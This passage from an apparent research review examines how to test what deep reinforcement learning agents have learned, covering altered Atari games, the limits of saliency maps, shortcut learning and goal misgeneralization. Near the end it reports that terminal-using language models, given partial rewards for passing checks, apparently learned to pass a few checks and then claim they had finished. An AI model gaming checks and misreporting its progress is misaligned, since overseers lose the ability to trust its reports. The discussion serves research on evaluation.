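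A more serious problem is that most of the test boards could never occur in a real game. The wall has six rows of 18 bricks, and each of the 108 boards has one column reduced to a single brick, with every other column intact. If that brick is below the top row, the ball had no way to reach the missing bricks above it. Barring bugs, ordinary play can therefore produce only the 18 boards where the remaining brick is in the top row. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) call states like the other 90 "unreachable", as distinct from "off-policy" states, which an agent could reach by acting differently.

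Unfamiliar screens can ruin an agent's play. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) describes an A3C agent that scored over 400 in normal Breakout and at most 3 in variants with the same dynamics. The Toybox agents kept returning the ball and sending it to their usual places, so a general breakdown does not explain why they missed the tunnels. But they might still be able to aim at a tunnel that looks like the ones they dug in training. The 18 reachable boards are the fairest test of this, so a separate analysis of them would be useful.

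The way each trial starts may also affect the results. Foley and colleagues noticed that the agent typically positioned the paddle to send a newly launched ball straight up. A brick that disappears within 17 steps must have been hit by one of the first shots, so part of the agent's apparent preference for a location could be a habitual response to the launch. Starting trials with the ball already in motion, at various positions, would distinguish the preference from the habit.

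Their most important observation, that the agents hit the same places whatever the board, came from watching them play. It would be easy to put a number on it. Pick a column $c$ and another column $c'$, and compare how often the agent's first shot lands in $c$ when each of them is hollow:

$$P(\text{hit } c \mid \text{do}(\text{hollow } c)) - P(\text{hit } c \mid \text{do}(\text{hollow } c'))$$

If the agent aims at tunnels, the difference should be well above zero for most columns. If it has a fixed habit, the difference should be close to zero, even for its favourite column.

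Later experiments on altered Breakout games have mostly changed features other than the tunnel. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers ten agents for each of four algorithms, including PPO and DQN. That would be a good sample for a tunnel test, but the paper changes only colours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also includes recoloured versions. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified set of Atari games, comes with eight ready-made changes to Breakout, such as gravity and a smaller paddle, but none sets up a partly built tunnel.

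### Does the Amidar agent avoid its enemies?

In Amidar, the player scores by walking along the line segments of a grid for the first time, and dies on touching any of five enemies. An agent that survives for long appears to be avoiding them. In the original game, however, the enemies seem to follow fixed paths, so it could also survive by memorising when each part of the board is safe. To tell these apart, Foley and colleagues tested one A2C agent in 2019 under four rules for how the enemies move:

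- They follow a lookup table of positions, as they did in training.
- They move diagonally and turn back at the edges of the board, a rule that players know as "Amidar movement".
- They choose a random direction at every junction.
- They wander at random until they see the player, then give chase.

For each rule, the team ran games with the enemies in their normal starting positions and games with all of them close to the player. They then repeated everything with the jump button disabled. (Jumping lets the player get past an enemy.)

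From the normal starting positions, the agent made easy progress at first whichever rule the enemies followed, because they start far away. It also did surprisingly well when they started nearby, but it was using up its jumps at the start of the game. Without jumps, it died quickly with enemies nearby unless they followed the lookup table. Foley and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent may have memorised the enemies' usual paths instead of learning to keep away from them.

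Memorisation is plausible, but this test does not establish it. The agent survived only in the condition where enemies followed the table, and those enemies immediately returned to their scheduled positions, so none stayed nearby. In the other conditions, five enemies surrounded a player that couldn't jump, and escape may have been impossible. A fairer test would place a single enemy a few steps away, leave an escape route open, and compare how often the agent turns back with and without the enemy.

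It is also unclear whether the agent jumped to avoid enemies. It may have jumped because they were close, using a means of avoidance that the game provides, or it may jump at the start of every game regardless of where they are, in which case it was lucky. Counting jumps in games with the enemies far away would show which.

Witty and colleagues, several of whom also belong to the Toybox team, found stronger evidence of memorisation. They trained agents with improved versions of DQN in their own editable Amidar and made small changes to the starting state. In one example, they filled in a single line segment, which leaves the player slightly closer to finishing the level, and the agent's reward fell to about a tenth. When they filled in up to four segments or moved the player to a new starting place, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment.

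Witty and colleagues also used better controls. To check whether the altered games were simply harder, they trained a new agent on each kind of change. These agents earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward with segments filled in and 90% with random starting places, so both versions were quite playable. The agent trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, which is puzzling because fewer enemies should make the game easier. They trained only one new agent per condition, so an unlucky training run could explain this.

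The original agents also failed when only the board or their own starting place had changed, so their trouble was not specific to enemies. Another agent began every training game with 50 random actions, which made its experience more varied. It scored almost twice as much in the altered games as an agent trained in the usual way. This suggests that the brittleness comes partly from always starting in the same state, and that the same algorithm could produce a less brittle agent.

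### Do agents shelter in Space Invaders?

In Space Invaders, aliens fire down at the player's ship. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their A3C agent's network was sensitive to the area above the ship, and suggested that this might help the agent tell whether it was protected. But in Foley and colleagues' shield test, the agent's preferred positions did not appear to change, whether it had all three shields, any one of them or none.

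The result doesn't support the idea that this agent shelters, but the agent may have had little reason to shelter in this game. In a note on negative results, Foley and colleagues called their version of Space Invaders "a fairly uninteresting game" because choosing actions at random can earn a fairly good score. They also found that the agent behaved the same way whether or not the enemies' behaviour was random. Toybox stops after the first level, and an agent that had to survive longer might have more use for cover.

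Greydanus and colleagues also credited their Space Invaders agent with "a sophisticated aiming strategy", in which it picks out an alien, tracks it and shoots it. The shield test does not address that claim. A tester could check it by removing the tracked alien just before the agent fires, and removing a different alien in a control condition. If the agent is aiming, it should hold its fire or switch targets more often when the tracked alien disappears than when the other one does.

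## Can heat maps of a network's inputs explain what an agent does?

Greydanus and colleagues inferred both the aiming strategy in Space Invaders and the "tunneling mode" in Breakout from saliency maps they interpreted by eye. Whether a map can support such conclusions depends partly on how it is computed.

### How to make a saliency map

Atrey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of saliency map:

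- A Jacobian map shows the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly.
- A perturbation map shows how much the output changes when the method alters one small patch of the image at a time.
- An object map works in a similar way, but the method hides a whole object, such as an enemy, by painting over it in the background colour.
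- An attention map comes from a network with an extra component that gives each region of the image a weight. The map shows those weights.

Jacobian maps are quick to compute, but Greydanus and colleagues found them hard to interpret, because the tiny changes that most affect the output often look like nothing that could happen in the game. They blurred patches instead. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M_{ij}$ a mask that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades with distance. The altered frame is

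$$I'_{ij} = (1 - M_{ij}) \odot I + M_{ij} \odot A$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The saliency of that location is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, the raw scores for each action, which the network turns into probabilities. Applying the same method to the network's estimate of future reward produces a second map.

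Because the formula squares the changes and adds them up, it discards their direction. Suppose an agent can move left or right, with logits of 2 and 0, so that it moves left 88% of the time. Blurring three different patches could have these effects:

| Logits after blurring (left, right) | Saliency | Probability of moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3, −1 | 1 | 98% |
| 3, 1 | 1 | 88% |

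All three patches would be equally bright on the map. But blurring the first makes the agent indifferent, blurring the second makes it more likely to go left, and blurring the third doesn't change what it does.

### What researchers conclude from maps

To find out how researchers use saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on the four kinds of map. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also inferred an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims had any further experimental support.

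Those three are informative because they all describe weaknesses. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps suggested that an agent had memorised its route, so the researchers put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent did not eat it. The same team found that a Space Invaders agent kept shooting from the left even after they turned the enemy formation upside down. In the submarine game Seaquest, another team suspected that an agent had not learned to surface for air. They watched it play several more games, and it died mostly by suffocation. The survey therefore shows that most claims were untested, but not that they were false.

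Some claims could not have been tested as worded. In the racing game Enduro, an agent has to overtake a set number of cars. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "the agent celebrates in advance", because the heat map's bright area moved from the cars to the on-screen counter when 13 cars remained. That movement can be measured, but no measurement could rule out a celebration. A testable claim would be that the agent drives differently when the counter is low, which a tester could check by changing the counter mid-race.

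### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues then tested three interpretations of heat maps, using Toybox and agents trained with A2C. They reasoned that if a map is bright somewhere because the network has learned a concept, the brightness should follow the concept when a tester moves it.

Researchers took a Breakout frame in which the saliency map was bright around a tunnel and slid the whole wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. The saliency still did not follow the tunnel when they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, or when they mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location. This rules out a general response to tunnels, but the network may still respond to a tunnel in the agent's usual place. The dependence on location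 also fits the gameplay tests, in which Toybox agents sent the ball to particular spots regardless of the board's layout.

The second experiment concerned the score display in Amidar, which was often as bright on the maps as the player's own character. The display has no effect on the game, but Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that always takes the same route could use the score to tell how far along it is. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed number in four ways:

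- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They changed it to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four alterations changed how much reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, typically because it died early. Atrey and colleagues singled out the two that made the number jump around as harmful. But the score's brightness on the heat maps over time stayed very close to its pattern in unaltered games. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the strongest correlation accounted for less than 8% of the variation.

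The paper's text describes all but one of these four correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table shows that three are significant. The relationship is weak either way, and the discrepancy matters little because the significance calculation treats about 1,000 successive moments of play as independent, which they are not. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero once an agent had died, which alone could produce some correlation.

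In the maps for Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which would suggest that the agent looks out for nearby enemies to avoid them. In the third experiment, the researchers tested this by moving enemies nearer or farther away. The effect on object maps was close to zero for all five enemies.

On the perturbation maps, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, they detected this link for only one of the five. They had fewer measurements for the other four, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also does not establish whether the agent avoids enemies, since the agent could do so without nearby ones being brighter on a map.

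### Accurate about pixels, misleading about strategy

In Amidar, the maps correctly showed that the score affects the network, since altering it changed how the agent played. But they did not show how the agent used the score, and they looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly. A claim about strategy has to specify which property of the pixels matters, which action that property favours, and what the agent is trying to achieve over many frames, and a map of one frame shows none of these. Bricks around a tunnel could be bright because the network has learned to recognise tunnels, or because the ball often goes there.

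A bright area may also have little to do with the agent's next move. A DQN's outputs reflect both how good the situation is and how much better one action is than another. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that the displayed score is a good indicator of how good the situation is. They compared five methods on DQN agents for four games, and four of the methods regularly highlighted the score. The fifth, SARFA, measures only what is specific to the chosen action, and it did not highlight the score in any of the maps they inspected.

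Heat maps can be wrong even about which pixels matter to the network. Huber and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map of a scrambled network should look very different from the original. Maps made with the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when only the output layer was scrambled, although that layer most directly affects the agent's choice. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely solved this problem.

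The other check began with a completely obscured image and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If a map is accurate, the network's output should recover quickly. No method did well in every version of this check, and most did best when the testers obscured pixels the same way the method did. In one version, which hid the image with random noise and measured the advantage of the chosen action, randomly generated maps slightly outperformed all five methods on Frostbite and Space Invaders. Changing how two of the methods altered the image improved their results in some versions and worsened them in others.

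### What maps are good for

Atrey and colleagues call saliency maps "an exploratory tool", a source of hypotheses that someone then has to test, and do not recommend abandoning them. For example, when Greydanus and colleagues saw that the maps of their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents did not track the ghosts, they checked the reward function and found that it gave no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

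They also showed that maps can expose a planted fault. They added pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained one set of agents with these hints and another with random values in their place. They could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% identified the agent without hints as the more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did afterwards. This test favoured maps because the students only needed to know where the agent's information came from. Some of the improvement could also have come from a second look, since the students always saw the maps second.

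Maps are more convincing when they lead to a prediction that could fail. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of frames. In Breakout, bricks accounted for about 60% of total saliency for agents trained with DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, but only about 20% for PPO and A2C agents. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Altering the score display or the border, which had low saliency, had no measurable effect on any group.

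The same researchers built a version of Pong with two balls and made trained agents choose between them. The agents usually went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference. These experiments support claims about which objects matter to an agent, but not about relationships between objects, such as the distance to an enemy. The researchers acknowledge that their totals can obscure these relationships.

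People who see only a heat map may learn very little about an agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to work out an agent's goal from an explanation of one of its decisions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

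| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% |

Participants' answers using saliency maps were consistent with guessing, and the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Participants were also generally overconfident. The comparison favours video, which shows what an agent does over time, while a SARFA map concerns a single action. But developers who use a map to work out an agent's goal face the same limitation.

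### Building the test into the explanation

Researchers have recently tried to check explanations before anyone relies on them. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three agents with different rewards in Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model drafts an explanation of an agent's decision, partly from tools that score how much each input matters, as saliency maps do. The system then splits the draft into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state and running the agent, and deletes or rewrites those that fail. For example, if the draft claims that the agent made a pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes one.

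To score the final explanation, a language model uses it to make five predictions about what the agent would do in other edited states. These are then checked against the agent's actual choices. On average, 46% of the predictions from tested explanations were correct, compared with 14% to 18% from untested explanations, which were just as fluent. When the language model reconsidered its draft without running any tests, 18% were correct.

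More than half of the predictions were wrong even after testing. The system also checks its drafts with the same kind of edit that the scoring uses, which gives it an advantage over methods that never see an edited state. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the system with one that could make the same number of extra queries but had no specific claims to test. They also did not check whether the explanations help people.

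Robotics researchers are adopting similar methods. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) mask regions of a robot's camera image to estimate how much each region affects the robot's actions. They report that the share of influence from irrelevant regions predicts how well the robot's policy generalises. But masking distorts the image, so it has the same weakness as perturbation maps.

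A tester can also intervene inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by altering the activations thought to represent an agent's plan. Such changes, too, can create conditions that never arise naturally, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across many methods. In its artificial examples, an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways while the network's behaviour still appears to confirm the tester's hypothesis.

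These checks test an explanation's predictions because nobody has an independent account of how a trained network works to compare the explanation with. Such an account does exist for the Atari console, which Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt in software in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. Their version supplies the gradients that many explanation methods need, and its memory and screen exactly matched those of a reference emulator in all 64 games they tested. Researchers can now use an explanation method to identify which parts of the console's memory control something on the screen, then check the result against the known design. So far Maier and colleagues have shown only that this is feasible, using the path from the joystick to the screen. A method that succeeds on the console could still fail on a trained agent.

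## Do high-scoring agents learn the task or a shortcut?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action during training but is not what the agent is meant to learn. Déletang and colleagues deliberately made the floor of their T-shaped maze such a cue. Commercial video games also contain shortcuts, though nobody put them there for testing. An agent that relies on a shortcut can score very well as long as the cue stays reliable. To expose this reliance, a tester has to break the link between the cue and the task while changing as little else as possible.

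### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles bounce a ball across the screen, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21. The game moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that an agent can therefore locate the ball by looking at either the ball itself or the opponent's paddle.

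Let $b_t$ be the height of the ball at time $t$ and $e_t$ the height of the opponent's paddle. One policy moves the agent's paddle towards $b_t$ and another moves it towards $e_t$. As long as $e_t \approx b_t$, the two policies make nearly the same moves and earn nearly the same score. But if the agent's paddle is at height 100, the ball is at 140, and the opponent's paddle has stopped at 60, the first policy moves the agent's paddle towards the ball and the second moves it away.

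Delfosse and colleagues tested agents in two altered versions of Pong. In NoEnemy, the opponent's paddle is invisible but keeps playing. In LazyEnemy, the paddle stays visible but, after returning the ball, stands still until the agent hits the ball back. Agents trained on ordinary Pong had trouble catching the ball in both versions. LazyEnemy is the more informative test because every object looks the same as in ordinary Pong, and an opponent that stands still part of the time should be no harder to beat.

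To create LazyEnemy, the testers had to find which part of the console's memory controls the opponent's paddle. *HackAtari*, from the same group, explains that two memory cells hold the paddle's height. Changing cell 50 has no effect, because the game overwrites it at the next step, but changing cell 21 moves the paddle. At every step, the software compares the ball's current and previous positions, and if the ball is travelling towards the agent, it resets the paddle to the height at which the opponent last touched the ball. Other changes are simpler. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting ten cells to 0 turns all the cars black, and setting another group of cells to the same number makes the cars drive in line.

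PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 points in that game and −12.6 in LazyEnemy, or a loss of about 21 to 8. Random play averaged −20.1, so these agents still returned some balls and may have been using both cues. Agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1, which shows that PPO can learn to play the altered game well.

Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect for an agent that plays properly, so they did not reveal the problem.

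Delfosse and colleagues also tried removing the suspected cause. They built agents that choose actions from a list of objects and relations, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle. After training, they converted each agent's small neural network into a readable decision tree. A person can also delete relations from the list before training. When they stopped the agent from using its distance to the opponent's paddle, it had to rely on other information, such as the ball's position, and the failure disappeared. This is better evidence of the cause than a fall in score alone, but it applies directly only to agents of this type. Agents that learn from pixels may fail for additional reasons.

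### Why make the task easier?

An agent may fail at an altered task because the alteration made the task harder. Testing on easier versions is meant to rule this out. If people do at least as well on the new version as on the original but the agent does much worse, the cause is more likely to be what the agent learned than added difficulty.

This assumes that a change that makes a game easier for people also makes it easier for an agent. One way to check is to train new agents on the altered game, as the *HackAtari* researchers did. These are some of their average scores, with three PPO agents per condition and at least three people per game:

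| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
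| Frostbite: ice blocks stop moving | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

Pong fits the argument well. People scored about the same in the original and altered versions, while the agents' scores fell by 28.6 points, even though new agents could learn the altered game. But people were already losing badly at Pong, so the drop only brought the agents' scores down to the human level. People and agents responded differently to the change, but people were not the better players in either version.

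Boxing with one arm is not an easier task. People did worse too, so their scores don't rule out that it is harder. But the retrained agents averaged 82.2, which shows that one arm is enough to win comfortably.

Kangaroo and Donkey Kong need a different explanation. In Kangaroo, the player has to climb to the top of the screen to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys also earns points. With the monkeys and coconuts removed, people could climb safely, but the agents scored nothing, and so did new agents trained on the safe version. An agent that starts with random actions will rarely reach the top, so without monkeys to punch it may never find a reward to learn from.

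The original Kangaroo agents earned rewards for punching monkeys, so they were not necessarily misled by a cue either. The test shows that a good score does not mean the agent is on its way to rescuing the baby. This is still useful to know, but the problem it reveals is in the reward function, whereas in Pong the reward was fine and the agent relied on the wrong part of the picture.

The human figures are rough. In Freeway, people's average rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when the cars were all made the same colour, which should hardly affect the difficulty. The rise could come from practice or from having so few players. People can also learn during a test, whereas the agents' networks no longer change. The argument still holds, because it depends only on people not getting worse, but the size of their improvement is unreliable.

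### Agents and people on 15 games

The same group ran a much larger comparison for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. It covers 17 games and several algorithms, including PPO and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game running in parallel. Each agent played 30 episodes per condition. To compare games with very different scoring systems, the researchers first calculated how far the agent's score exceeded that of random play in each version of a game. If this margin is $D$ in the original game and $D'$ in the modified one, the performance change is

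$$\frac{D' - D}{|D|}$$

Subtracting the random score matters because some changes to a game give points to any agent, however it plays. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent is no better than random in the modified game. If random play scores −20.1 in both versions of Pong, the change for the PPO agents in the table is $(7.5 - 36.1)/36.1$, or about −0.79.

The comparison between agents and people covered 15 of the games. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10, while people improved on 13. Some failures are hard to attribute to difficulty. For example, agents failed to cross the road in Freeway when the cars had stopped.

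IMPALA still scored above the human level on average across the variations. The paper's title is therefore misleading if "not even close" refers to the level of play. The gap the experiments found is in adapting to a change without further training.

The team also tested agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels. These agents did better overall, and colour changes hardly affected them, but they still failed on many gameplay changes.

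The paper gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, and the number of participants as both 128 and 134. The participant count is probably 128, since 160 people completed the study and the researchers kept 128 of them. The paper's listing shows only one version, from May 2025, which does not resolve either discrepancy. Neither is large enough to affect the main result.

In October 2026, *JAXtari* extended the tests to a wider set of changes. It trained PPO agents on rebuilt versions of 15 games, with three training runs per game, and tested each agent for ten episodes in each altered version. Scores fell in most cases, even when the change made the game easier or only replaced the objects' images. Rebuilding the games also allows changes that editing the console's memory does not, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. That would be a good way to test whether an agent climbs ladders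 or follows a memorised route.

The developers warn that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, which makes a fall in score ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, gameplay and reward separately, and distinguishing easier versions from harder ones. The Pong finding, both HackAtari papers and JAXtari come from overlapping groups of researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

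### Earlier tests and the moved coin

Other groups had found similar failures earlier. Kansky and colleagues rearranged the bricks in Breakout in 2017, and Witty and colleagues made small changes to Amidar in 2018. One of the Amidar changes, filling in a line segment, already tested agents on a slightly easier task, because it left the player with less to do. Witty and colleagues used newly trained agents to check the difficulty and did not compare them with people.

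In these studies, the agents mostly played badly after the change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a different kind of failure in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they headed for the end of the level and often ignored the coin.

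Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers intended. Such an agent may be more concerning than one that breaks down, because its behaviour can look purposeful and successful until somebody checks what it achieves.

Moving the coin reveals whether the agent goes to the coin or to the end of the level, which could not be determined from training. It does not fully reveal what the agent learned, because an agent that heads for the wall at the end of the level would behave much like one that keeps moving right whenever the way is clear. A tester could distinguish the two by building a level in which the route to the end wall leads left.

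### Poor perception or the wrong goal?

The main objection to treating a collapse in performance as evidence of a shortcut or a wrong goal is that the agent may not have recognised the altered scene. A network that has seen only one version of a game may produce arbitrary outputs when the picture changes, just as a person who knows where they are going might stumble under flickering lights.

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) provides strong support for this objection, although its aim was to improve agents. The team trained PPO agents on 13 Atari games, with five training runs per game, then shifted the picture slightly by trimming part of its empty border. The objects' relative positions, the rules and the rewards stayed the same. Agents trained on pixels lost 88% of their performance. A network that ties its responses to particular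 places on the screen would fail in the same way, even if it had not learned a mistaken goal.

They also trained agents that receive objects' positions in place of pixels. For some of these agents the positions were absolute, measured from a corner of the screen. For others they were relative, usually measured from the player's character. The researchers tried both kinds of input with a simple network and with a transformer, the kind of network that underlies most language models. They tested all the agents on shifted pictures and on HackAtari's altered games, using ten games for each test:

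| Agent's input | Performance lost when the picture shifts | Performance lost in altered games |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Absolute positions, simple network | 44% | 62% |
| Relative positions, simple network | 5% | 7% |
| Absolute positions, transformer | 50% | 30% |
| Relative positions, transformer | 1% | 4% |

Shifting the picture does not change relative positions, so the small losses for those inputs in the first column are just variation between test games. In the second column, changing how the agent with the simple network received positions cut the loss from 62% to 7%, although the reward and the training algorithm were the same. The earlier results for agents given objects therefore do not rule out perception as the cause of failures when the gameplay changes, because the way a list of objects describes the scene can itself make an agent brittle.

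The comparison shows that a wrong goal is not the only plausible explanation for a large drop. It does not prove that the fragile agents had the right goal. Each agent trained from scratch, so an agent with relative positions could have learned a different strategy as well as a better way of recognising situations.

The pixel agents' loss of only 7% in the altered games is also odd, since *HackAtari* and *JAXtari* found much larger falls for PPO agents in many games. The measures differ slightly, because Derstroff and colleagues compare scores with the lowest possible score instead of with random play. This makes little difference in Pong, where a fall from 16.0 to −12.6 would count as a loss of 77% instead of 79%. Their averaging method may matter more. They used the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results, so an agent could fail completely in two of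 the ten games and still get a good overall figure.

The choice of changes probably matters too. Derstroff and colleagues' ten changes included removing one shield in Space Invaders and adding gravity to Breakout, and only some of them appeared in the earlier tests. They also trained their agents on games where each action had a 25% chance of being replaced by a repeat of the previous one, which gives an agent more varied experience. *JAXtari* left this randomness out. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so the general size of the problem remains uncertain.

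Predicting how an agent will fail gives better evidence of what it has learned. An agent that learned a shortcut should make a particular mistake, rather than the inconsistent mistakes expected of a confused agent. CoinRun provides this kind of evidence because the agents skilfully went to a specific wrong place. So does the T-shaped maze, where agent A's choices varied with the floor.

For Pong, a tester could repeat the same flight of the ball with the opponent's paddle held high in one run and low in the other. If $p$ is the height of the agent's paddle when the ball arrives, the quantity to measure is

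$$E[p \mid \text{do}(e = \text{high})] - E[p \mid \text{do}(e = \text{low})]$$

The difference should be close to zero if the agent follows only the ball. If it follows the opponent, the difference should be clearly positive and grow as the two positions move further apart. A confused agent might miss the ball in both runs, but its paddle should not track the opponent's. The LazyEnemy scores are consistent with a shortcut, but they cannot show where the paddle went when the agent missed.

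Even a clear result in that test would not establish what the agent's goal is. Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong problem as goal misalignment. But an agent that aims to line up with the opponent's paddle would make the same moves, in both the ordinary and the altered game, as one that aims to return the ball and uses the opponent's paddle to locate it. The second agent has the right goal but a poor source of information. It is therefore safer to say only that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle. Speaking of a wrong goal is more natural in CoinRun, because the coin was in plain view and the agent's skills still worked. That interpretation would be stronger if a test showed that the agent could recognise a coin in an unusual place.

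### Removing the shortcut

One remedy is to hide the misleading cue from the agent. Deleting the distance to the opponent's paddle did this in Pong, and using relative positions hides where objects are on the screen. But someone has to know which information to hide. Derstroff and colleagues illustrated this with a game of tag in which the agent chases a moving target among distracting objects. The transformer agent made 22.4 catches per episode when they measured positions from the player, but 0.7 when they measured from one of the distracting objects. Relative positions also would not remove the Pong shortcut, since the opponent's paddle would still be in the input.

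The other remedy is to vary the training tasks so that the cue stops being reliable, as with the PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues' agent that began each training game with random actions also coped better with altered games. But variety helps only if it breaks the link between the cue and the reward. CoinRun automatically generates levels with different layouts and graphics, yet the agents still learned to run to the end because the coin was always there during training. *HackAtari* cites this as a sign that varied scenery may not be enough.

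*JAXtari* makes it easy to vary many features of a game at once during training and proposes doing so to prevent shortcuts, but this has not yet been tested. A good test would leave some kinds of change out of training entirely, because an agent trained against opponents of many speeds may cope with a new speed and still fail when the opponent stands still.

Some evidence on varied training comes from language models that type commands into a computer terminal. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares models trained on either a narrow or a diverse set of examples before reinforcement learning. The two groups performed about equally well before reinforcement learning, but afterwards the models trained on diverse examples performed substantially better. The researchers attribute this gap to learning diverse skills first.

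They also found that reinforcement learning could make a model better at tasks like those in training but worse at unfamiliar ones. This happened when the model earned partial rewards for passing some of a task's automatic checks. The researchers suspect that it learned to pass a few of the checks and then say it had finished.

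## Do agents trained together cooperate, communicate and use tools as reported?

An agent that trains with a partner can learn another kind of shortcut, which is to rely on that partner's habits. The pair may then score well even though neither could work with anyone else. Researchers have studied this mostly in Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs share a kitchen. In the simplified research version, the chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points.

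### Unit tests for a cooking partner

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, asked whether agents trained with simulated human partners could handle the odd situations that real people create. The average reward is a poor guide because such situations are rare. Trials with real people were not much better, because people's play varied so much that only a huge sample would have revealed differences between agents. The researchers therefore wrote unit tests in three categories:

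- State tests put the agent in an unusual situation, such as a kitchen with dishes all over the counters. The right response is about the same whoever the partner is.
- Partner tests involve a partner whose behaviour affects what the agent should do. For example, if the other chef insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should move.
- Memory tests involve a partner whom the agent can identify only from past behaviour. A chef who has stood still for a long time has probably left the keyboard, so the agent should take over that chef's jobs.

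To write a test, Knott and colleagues started with a general situation and added details until a person with time to think would have no doubt about the right move. In one test, a pot needs onions, the partner is already holding a dish, and the agent is in the best position to fetch an onion. The agent passes if it puts an onion in the pot within the time limit. The partner's dish makes the answer clear, because if the partner were holding nothing, fetching a dish could be just as sensible, depending on how the partner likes to play. The researchers discarded the few situations they could not make unambiguous.

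A programmer usually needs only one or two tests per situation, but Knott and colleagues made several versions of each, with the chefs and objects in different places, because a learned agent may fetch the onion from one starting square and ignore it from another. The tests cover ten kinds of situation in four kitchens, and an agent's score is its average success rate over 50 trials.

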